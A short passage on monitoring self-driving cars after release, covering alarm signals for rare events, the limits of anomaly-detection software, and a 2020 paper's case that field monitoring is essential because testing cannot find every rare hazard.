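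Random samples contain few rare events, so the company also needs alarms. Useful signals include hard braking, a pedestrian whom the system first detects at ten metres, and an object that the lidar finds and the camera doesn't. Software that flags unusual images can help with conditions outside the training data, but it can miss a change in how often familiar conditions occur, because each image may still look normal, as Li and colleagues note. Alarms also miss some failures. If every sensor misses a pedestrian on the pavement and the car drives past without incident, only a person who reviews the footage will notice.

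Some unknown conditions will remain at release, however long the company tests. *Positive Trust Balance for Self-Driving Car Deployment* (2020) argues that if hazards come from a very large number of rare events, finding enough of them before deployment may cost more than any company can afford. The paper therefore considers field monitoring essential, though monitoring reveals some of these hazards only after cars with passengers have encountered them.
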